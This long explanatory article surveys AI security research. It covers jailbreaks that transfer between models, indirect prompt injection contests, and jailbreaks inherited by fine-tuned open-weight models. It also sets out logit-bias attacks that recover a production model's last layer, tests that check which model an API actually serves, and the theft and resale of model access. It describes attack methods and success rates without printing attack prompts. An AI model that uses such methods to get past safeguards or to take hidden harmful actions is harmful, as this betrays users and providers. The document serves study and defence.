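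This may be partly because developers train on much of the same data, and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that this overlap could make shared failures worse. But a wrong answer about Colombian law is not a security hole, and more direct evidence of shared security holes comes from researchers who took attacks that worked on one model and tried them on others.

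### Attacks that carry over between models

Transferability, which Papernot and colleagues had used against digit classifiers in 2016, turned out to affect chatbots as well. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, prepared jailbreaks automatically on small open-weight models. They then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests:

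| Model | Request alone | With the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

In these figures, a request counts as successful if any of several jailbreaks worked. The best single short jailbreak succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The figures for GPT-3.5 may also be high because it is related to Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

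The results were surprising in 2023, but they are a poor guide to present risk. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the same method and reports success rates of 7.5% on Microsoft's Phi-2, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4. The tests differed too much to show a trend, but they do show that the success rate depends heavily on the set-up. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that success varies with the model, the request and the strength of the attack. The type of input also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that jailbreaks hidden in images mostly failed to carry over between models that read both pictures and text, unless the models represented their inputs in very similar ways.

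Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a similar pattern with text. They tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 inputs, made by combining 313 harmful requests with 33 known types of jailbreak, and collected ten answers to each. They measured how alike two models were by giving both 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether their internal representations placed the same prompts close together. Among the most similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made the two more alike, and attacks carried over better. This fits the explanation that Vicuna's training helped the attacks on GPT-3.5.

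Public competitions provide more recent evidence, and people rather than programs wrote most of the attacks in them. Gray Swan, a security company, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated applications, such as shopping assistants and medical record systems. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Most successful attacks were tailored to one model and one application, but some worked much more widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one attack template in which only the harmful request changed. It worked in 58% of the tested scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is probably the clearest measurement of what ATLAS warns about, because each percentage covers one model across different applications.

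Gray Swan's next large competition focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't tell the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

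The researchers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model may therefore get past many others with little extra work, but practice on a weak model is little help against a strong one.

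Success rates of 44% to 81% are higher than they may seem, because attacks often failed even when rerun on the model they first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues describe rates of 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models as comparatively good.

One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This comes close to the attacker in the arithmetic who searches only once. However, attacking was easier in the competition than in real life, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for another, so the results may exaggerate how naturally attacks spread between models.

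Newer models have replaced many of those in the test. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has since started a three-week contest against agent products already in use. That contest's results could reveal more about shared faults, because finished products have protections that a simulated scenario may lack.

### Inherited faults in open-weight models

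Many companies download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately. Outsiders may never be able to query the fine-tuned model, but they can examine the open-weight model it came from.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether that is enough. They took eight open-weight models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each one separately on five sets of examples covering general tasks, coding and mathematics. The 40 descendants still refused nearly all harmful requests when the researchers asked directly. The researchers then prepared jailbreaks for 100 such requests using the base model, without querying the descendant they were going to attack. The table gives average success rates across the five descendants, for their own method and for the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues:

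| Base model | New method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 24.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 85.6% | 39.6% |

Jailbreaks usually worked best on descendants of the model used to prepare them, which is good evidence that the descendants had inherited the weakness. They often worked on descendants of the other models too, though less well. For example, jailbreaks prepared on Llama 2 13B succeeded against these about 37% of the time on average.

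These rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve against a commercial product. The researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, with a single pass through each set of examples, and the models were small. To attack one descendant, their method also used the other four descendants of the same base model, and a real attacker would have to create those four. More thorough changes might remove more of the inherited weakness, but success rates were still between 54% and 76% after additional training with human feedback, a common way to improve safety.

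Rehearsing on a downloaded model is also private. The attacker needs no API key, pays no provider and faces no rate limit, and the victim may see no evidence of the rehearsal before the attack.

Faults are also harder to repair. The developer of a base model can publish a safer version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Some companies will never hear about the fault, and those that do have to obtain the new version, repeat their fine-tuning and replace the model in their products.

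### Shared fixes and separate safeguards

A fault in a hosted model can spread to every application that uses it, but the provider can also correct the model on its own servers, and every application benefits without its developer doing anything. Bommasani and colleagues counted this among the main advantages of foundation models, and *Foundation models in brief* suggests that adapted models may inherit resistance to attack as well as weaknesses. By contrast, Cylance's fix had to reach many separate computers, and the home edition was still vulnerable weeks later.

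Some evidence suggests that newer models block older attacks. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro, though, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one. An application also benefits from a new version only if its developer switches to it.

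The provider can also see more than any one customer. An odd message that gives a single shop little reason to worry gives the provider good reason to investigate if it arrives at 50 applications. The provider can only see this pattern for models on its own servers, and it may not always be able to distinguish attacks from ordinary use.

Each application adds a system prompt and tool permissions to the model, and may also filter inputs and outputs. These additions are perhaps the best reason to doubt that all 100 applications would fail together. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website appeared to have a filter that its API lacked, so an attack tested on the API could have failed on the website.

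The competitions show large differences of this kind. Even the template that worked in 58% of scenarios on one Gemini model failed in the rest. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, but 8.9% when it called tools directly. The most successful strategies also differed between coding, tool use and computer use.

To include these differences in the arithmetic, suppose the shared model has a 10% chance of a fault, and each application's own protections independently block half of the attacks that use it. Each application still has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, and the expected number of vulnerable applications is still 5. But if the fault exists, about 50 applications are vulnerable instead of all 100. The attacker's attempts on the other 50 or so fail, and any of those failures could alert somebody. The standard deviation is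 about 15, compared with 21.8 for complete sharing and 2.2 for complete independence.

Some protections are too weak to make much difference. When Tan and colleagues included a standing reminder to behave safely in the fine-tuned models' instructions, the success rate of attacks on descendants of Llama 2 7B fell only from 69.6% to 64.8%. A filter that looked for unnatural text stopped none of their attacks.

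Limits on what an application can do are more dependable because they don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions. If ordinary software caps the shop assistant's refunds at £20 and checks each one against a real order, a successful jailbreak can still cost the shop money, but not much.

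## 2024: Outputs expose part of a production language model

By 2023, few researchers expected anyone to recover the weights of a large language model through its API. The models were far too big for the equation-solving attacks of 2016. Later attacks copied small neural networks almost exactly, but they worked by changing an input very slightly and measuring how the output changed. Text can't be changed that slightly because a prompt consists of whole tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Language models also contain types of layers those attacks couldn't handle, and their APIs return scores with limited precision.

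In March 2024, two groups independently published ways to use a commercial language model's outputs to learn about its last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) both showed how to work out the layer's size and, at a higher price, most of the information about its weights. The methods did not reveal the other layers, which make up almost all of a large model.

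### How outputs reveal the last layer

After processing a prompt, a language model has a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$. The last layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. The result is the list of logits:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

The hidden vector changes with every prompt, but $W$ stays the same. The hidden size $d$ is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

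Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which give these logits:

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. The third is exactly twice the first minus the second, so it adds no new information. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two. The attacker concludes that the hidden size is two.

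If the attacker puts the outputs for many prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$, then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$, or its number of independent columns, can't exceed $d$. It equals $d$ once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, as long as the model uses all of its dimensions.

The same outputs also reveal most of $W$. In the toy case, the first two columns give token A the row (1, 3) and token B the row (2, 1), where the true rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker has $W$ multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, which changes the numbers but preserves relationships between tokens. For example, C's row is still the sum of A's and B's.

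More queries wouldn't identify the last layer exactly. For any invertible matrix $G$, a model with the last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}\mathbf{h}$ would produce the same logits as one with $W$ and $\mathbf{h}$, because $G$ and $G^{-1}$ cancel out. Researchers therefore say that the attack recovers the layer "up to a linear transformation". Carlini and colleagues showed that, in a real language model, the number of unknowns could in principle be cut by about half, but they had no efficient method for doing this.

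Unlike the toy example, real APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, so the attacker first subtracts each prompt's average to remove the constant by which the two differ. Rounding errors also prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits the outputs into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes fall sharply after the last real direction, when only rounding noise is left.

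Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models whose hidden dimensions were public. Their estimates for five of them were within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

### Logit bias

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, out of about 100,000 in the vocabulary of its newer models. But OpenAI and Google also offered a setting called logit bias, which lets the caller add a number to the logits of particular tokens. Developers use it to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. An attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

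Suppose the attacker adds a bias $B$ to token $i$ and compares it with the token that was already the likeliest, $R$. Subtracting one log-probability, $y_R$, from the other, $y_i$, again removes the constant:

$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B$$

If the toy model's API shows only the two most likely tokens, it returns D and C for the first prompt and does not show E. With a bias of 10 on E, the API returns −0.01 for E and −5.01 for D. E is 5 ahead of D with the bias, so it would be 5 behind without it, which matches the true logits of −1 for E and 4 for D.

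With five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals four new logits, because the reference token takes one place. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering one complete output from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden size $d$ takes far fewer queries, because the attacker can ignore most of the vocabulary and track slightly more than $d$ tokens.

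### The attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models, and confirmed that all five of the sizes they found were correct:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
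| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, both small models that OpenAI has since retired. To check the result, they aligned it with the real weights using the best-fitting linear transformation, then measured the difference. The typical error was about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open-weight models. They did not extract the layer from the other three models, in order to protect the weights, and they deleted the data they had collected. OpenAI asked them not to publish the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

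Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000 and found the sharp fall between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed the true size was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs could have inflated the count.

The guess of 4,096 is less certain than the measurement. The confirmed hidden size of babbage-002, 1,536, isn't a power of two. All three published sizes in the table are multiples of 512, and so is 4,608, which lies within the range that Finlayson and colleagues measured. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 are about that big, but that estimate depends on the same guess.

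The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden size of 8,192, the share is about 0.4%. A thief who has only this layer can't generate text, because the earlier layers produce the hidden vectors. The method also can't simply continue to the next layer down, because it relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the steps before it are not linear.

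Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. A competitor would learn the model's width, which roughly indicates its total size, and might find the layer useful in a later attack. Someone who wants the model's abilities would do better to train another model on its answers. The experiment matters mostly because it recovered exact information about the weights of a commercial language model, which many specialists, including some of the researchers themselves, had considered impractical.

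### How the providers responded

The group's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the history. The group first thought of the method in 2020 but didn't realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected providers that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so it wasn't vulnerable.

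OpenAI kept both features but separated them. Logit bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user dated the change to about 4 March and added that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five. Even 20 scores are of little use for this attack if the attacker can't choose the tokens.

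The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker can still raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. For token E in the toy model, that bias is 5. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as before. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a simpler version would raise the cost of mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo from $410 to $16,384.

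Only one attacker has to pay that price. Someone who knows that C is always A plus B, D is twice A plus B, and E is A minus B needs only A and B to work out the other three values in any new output. If the first attacker publishes those relationships, everyone else can get complete outputs more cheaply.

Complete outputs can also be used to work out a hidden prompt, such as an application's system prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to do this from a model's log-probabilities. According to the paper, OpenAI's API still allowed the search with logit bias a year after the change.

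A provider could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, but either change would take away a feature that some honest developers use. It could also disguise the model, as Carlini and colleagues did when they added meaningless dimensions to GPT-2 Small so that it appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024. Finlayson and colleagues thought that providers might do better to leave the interface unchanged, because customers can use the same information to check what they are buying.

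### Checking which model an API serves

Many companies host the same open-weight models and compete on price. A host can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by quietly substituting a cheaper one. The customer sees only the model's name and answers.

The relationships between logits can serve as a signature. If someone claims that an output came from the toy model but C isn't the sum of A and B, a different model produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers published many versions saved during training. An output from one version matched that version's signature and none of the others they tried, including those saved just before and after it. The signature can also help explain why a model's logits have changed. If the relationships still hold, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt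 or retrained only part of the model. If the relationships have changed too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. This check needs complete outputs, so it is harder for auditors to run when providers restrict outputs to hinder theft.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and compares the answers position by position. Let $k$ be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match, $P$ the trusted copy and $Q$ the API. The test computes

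$$k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

If the API and the trusted copy run the same model, answers from different sides resemble each other as much as answers from the same side do, and the result is close to zero. If two answers from the same side match in 12 places on average and two from different sides match in 8, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. To check whether chance could explain such a gap, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sides many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

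The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test, it detected every such swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

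In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular hosts, that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights that Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses, and the company had no part in the research.)

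A host can fail the test without cheating, because quantisation, a software mistake or a hidden system prompt can also change the answers. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) cites an experiment in which a hidden prompt caused Gao and colleagues' test to reject genuine models 67% of the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass covers only the answers in the sample.

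Where log-probabilities are available, they make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a model the letter "x", asked for one token, and repeated this ten times. Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

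They then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine across 14 endpoints at one host, Fireworks. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also requires an API that returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so.

### Identifying a model from single words

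Text can also identify a model when no trusted copy is available for comparison. LLMmap, described earlier, trained a separate model to do this. Parikh used a simpler method, counting one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell". Most models output "lavender", but a model that outputs "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) tends to do so again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have produced them.

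Using forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. A system prompt lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method always picks the closest model on its list, so its result can be misleading if the actual model isn't on the list.

In October 2026, Parikh used it to check 96 endpoints on OpenRouter for $7.20, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the others served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When asked, it identified itself as Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed for matched Gemma 4's. Another looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unexplained. These results look better than those of 2024, but the two audits can't be compared directly. Parikh's method picks out the closest match, so a slightly altered model can still pass.

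Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens after sending xAI's Grok 4.7 a one-line question that used 12 tokens on GPT-4o. The extra amount was the same for every message, which suggests that either xAI or OpenRouter had added a long hidden prompt.

### Estimating a model's size under tighter restrictions

An attacker who can't see many log-probabilities can try to estimate them by counting how often the model produces each token. If a model continues a sentence with "rain" in 4 of 16 attempts, the probability of "rain" is around 25%. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses such rough estimates to test whether one model derives from another. Such estimates are much too coarse for the linear algebra used in the 2024 attacks, which depends on distinguishing real directions from rounding noise.

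In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the hidden size using only the log-probability of the token the model chose, with no logit bias. They say that most commercial APIs now show no more than this, although OpenAI's documentation still offers up to 20 log-probabilities for some models. They mainly struggled to observe the same tokens after many different prompts, because they could no longer request particular ones. They therefore sent 20,000 prompts, each made of five random characters from scripts including Braille and Arabic, which made the next token hard to predict and the outputs vary widely. They sampled each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that had appeared for most prompts, and estimated the hidden size from the number of independent directions in the log-probabilities.

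Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The researchers also estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters by timing the answers to long prompts, because a model with more layers takes longer to process them. For models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden size, 25% for the number of layers and 65% for the parameter count.

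The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias method. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. The researchers ran it on their own computers, without rate limits or monitoring for unusual traffic. A commercial API provider would easily notice so many five-character prompts.

A method published by Bojie Li in 2026, and described by Ellis and colleagues, may be an easier way to estimate a model's size because it needs only ordinary text answers. The tester asks about obscure facts that a model can't work out by reasoning and must have memorised. Larger models can store more of these facts, so the share of correct answers gives a rough parameter count once the method has been calibrated on open-weight models of known size.

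## 2024 to 2026: Access itself is stolen and resold

In early 2024, researchers paid for the queries they used to recover part of OpenAI's models. By that spring, criminals were preparing to run queries on Claude at other people's expense. Criminals steal access partly because the best models are expensive to use and their developers don't sell them everywhere. Providers also close accounts linked to malicious activity, and paying for an account leaves a trail that investigators can follow, as the security company Intezer notes in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*.

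### The first LLMjacking report

The word "LLMjacking" comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. In May 2024, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an attack that began on a computer running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The intruders got in through the flaw and copied the owner's cloud credentials. Cloud companies such as Amazon offer language models from several developers alongside storage and computing, so credentials stolen from a website can also give access to Claude.

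To find out what the credentials could do, the thieves then used a script that could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. On Bedrock, they asked Claude for an answer of an impossible length. Amazon would return an error about the length if the account had access to the model, and would refuse the request outright if it didn't. The model generated nothing in either case, so the check used no tokens.

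They also checked whether the owner was recording prompts and answers. Amazon's standard activity log shows that someone called a model, but not what they wrote. To keep the text, the owner has to turn on a separate log.

Brucato did not report a sale, and the evidence that the thieves planned to sell the access was indirect. Their script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials, and some of the requests in the attack matched that program. Its developers say it will not use an Amazon key that has logging turned on, for "privacy".

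Brucato calculated the report's best-known figure, a cost of over $46,000 a day, from Claude 2's prices and Amazon's usage limits. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, and Brucato used the average, $0.016. Amazon allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. For four regions, the total is $46,080 a day.

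No victim in the report received such a bill. The calculation assumes that thieves use every available token in all four regions, day and night, and that half the tokens are input and half are output. If three quarters were input, the same traffic would cost $34,560. The figure is mainly a rough ceiling on the charges Amazon's limits allowed at the time. Thieves who reached those limits would also prevent the owner from using the model.

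By September 2024, Sysdig had raised its worst-case estimate to more than $100,000 a day. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* also reports a tenfold increase in LLM requests during July. The buyers included people in sanctioned countries and users the providers had banned, so some could not have bought access openly.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into "creators", who wrote the tools; "providers", who adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels; and "users", who generated content.

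Microsoft says the group collected API keys that its customers had accidentally exposed, used them to get into the customers' accounts, and altered what the service would produce. The group then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content. The buyers didn't need to know how to steal a key or get past a safeguard, because other members of the network had done both.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* names four defendants and leaves the rest unidentified. It alleges that they used the service to make misogynistic images, nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities, and other sexually explicit material. Most LLMjacking harms the account owner, who gets the bill. This case also harmed the people in the images, and refunding the account owner or revoking the stolen key would not help them.

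In the suit, Microsoft accuses the group of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. It also accuses the group of breaking copyright and racketeering laws and Microsoft's own rules for using the service. The court issued temporary orders that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the group. Such orders do not decide whether the allegations are true.

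Microsoft now also calls the operation FizzDogg, and its summary *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes it in the past tense. Even if the group no longer operates, its customers could have moved to another seller.

### Unprotected servers and Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own servers, using programs such as Ollama and vLLM. If a server is reachable from the internet and doesn't require a password, anyone who finds it can use the model without stealing a key. The owner pays for computing rather than by the token, so there may be no sudden bill to reveal the intrusion. The model's developer can't detect it because the requests never reach the developer's systems.

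These servers are easy to find because search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually scan the internet and list the machines that respond. Researchers at Pillar Security set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated badly configured AI servers, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a resale business discovered through the honeypot.

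The operation had three stages. Automated scanners found exposed servers. Other machines then tested them by trying common placeholder keys, listing the available models and checking the quality of the answers. Finally, a website called "The Unified LLM API Gateway" sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. The site was still running when the report came out.

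The researchers link the testing to the website through shared internet addresses and trace the site to a person who uses the name "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. The link to the scanners is weaker. The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average. The group could have had its own scanners or simply read the results on Shodan.

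Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several groups, not to this operation alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. Pillar found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the resale site.

Honeypots are good at showing what attackers try. A decoy has no real users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious, and researchers can record each step. But the number of sessions doesn't show how many real servers attackers got into, how much access they sold or how much anyone lost. One program that returns every few minutes can produce thousands of sessions, and the total also depends on how many decoys the researchers run and how tempting those decoys are.

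### How relays pool accounts

The resale site in Operation Bizarre Bazaar was a relay. Many other relays sell to ordinary developers, some of whom don't know where the access comes from. In China, where people often call them transfer stations, sellers advertise on marketplaces such as Taobao. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes sellers who offer several AI services through prepaid credits that customers can buy anonymously.

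A customer gets a key from the relay and enters the relay's web address in place of the provider's. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay checks the customer's key, chooses one of the provider accounts in its pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The relay then passes the answer back and records how many tokens the customer used.

Starting a business that resells model access takes little programming. *Real Money, Fake Models* identifies 17 unofficial resellers. Of these, 11 used systems based mainly on OneAPI or its offshoot NewAPI, which are open-source programs for managing keys and routing requests. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the paper was written.

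A relay that pays full price can't sell at a large discount for long. Unit 42 says many operators therefore use stolen credentials. An operator can also share one flat-rate subscription among several customers who each use it for, say, two hours a day. Other relays can deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise, or charge for more tokens than the customer used. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many relays use each method.

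Some relays open accounts under false names. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, and its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says relays get around this with "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One of these networks had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, according to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

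Spreading the traffic also makes each account look less unusual. If a relay with 20,000 accounts handles a million requests a day, the average account sends 50, which is normal for a small developer. The relay can mix different customers' requests in one account. Anthropic says the large network mixed ordinary traffic with queries meant for distillation. Banning an account may therefore cut off a student or a programmer as well as the customer the provider wanted to stop.

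### What relay customers receive

*Real Money, Fake Models* tested eight models at each of three resellers, using LLMmap, the identification method described earlier. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" looked like the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Saving money can't easily explain every mismatch, because four of the 11 looked like a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. Careless routing could produce that result, and so could a mistake by the test. The test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves to check it. At that rate, there would be about one false alarm in 24, so the test's known error rate can't account for most of the failures.

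A relay can also give worse answers without changing the model. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%, yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper does not establish the cause, but the relays may have changed the settings or added instructions, or all three may have bought from the same faulty supplier.

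A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It put the same questions to the relays and the official APIs, using questions that these models could answer but at least two cheaper models usually could not. Seven of the ten low-price relays differed noticeably from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not firmly established.

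Some relays differed from the official models much more than others. One cheap relay's Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model, and did almost as badly when the researchers retested it 11 to 18 days later. Another cheap relay made no mistakes. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model they retested had changed from suspicious to normal or the other way round.

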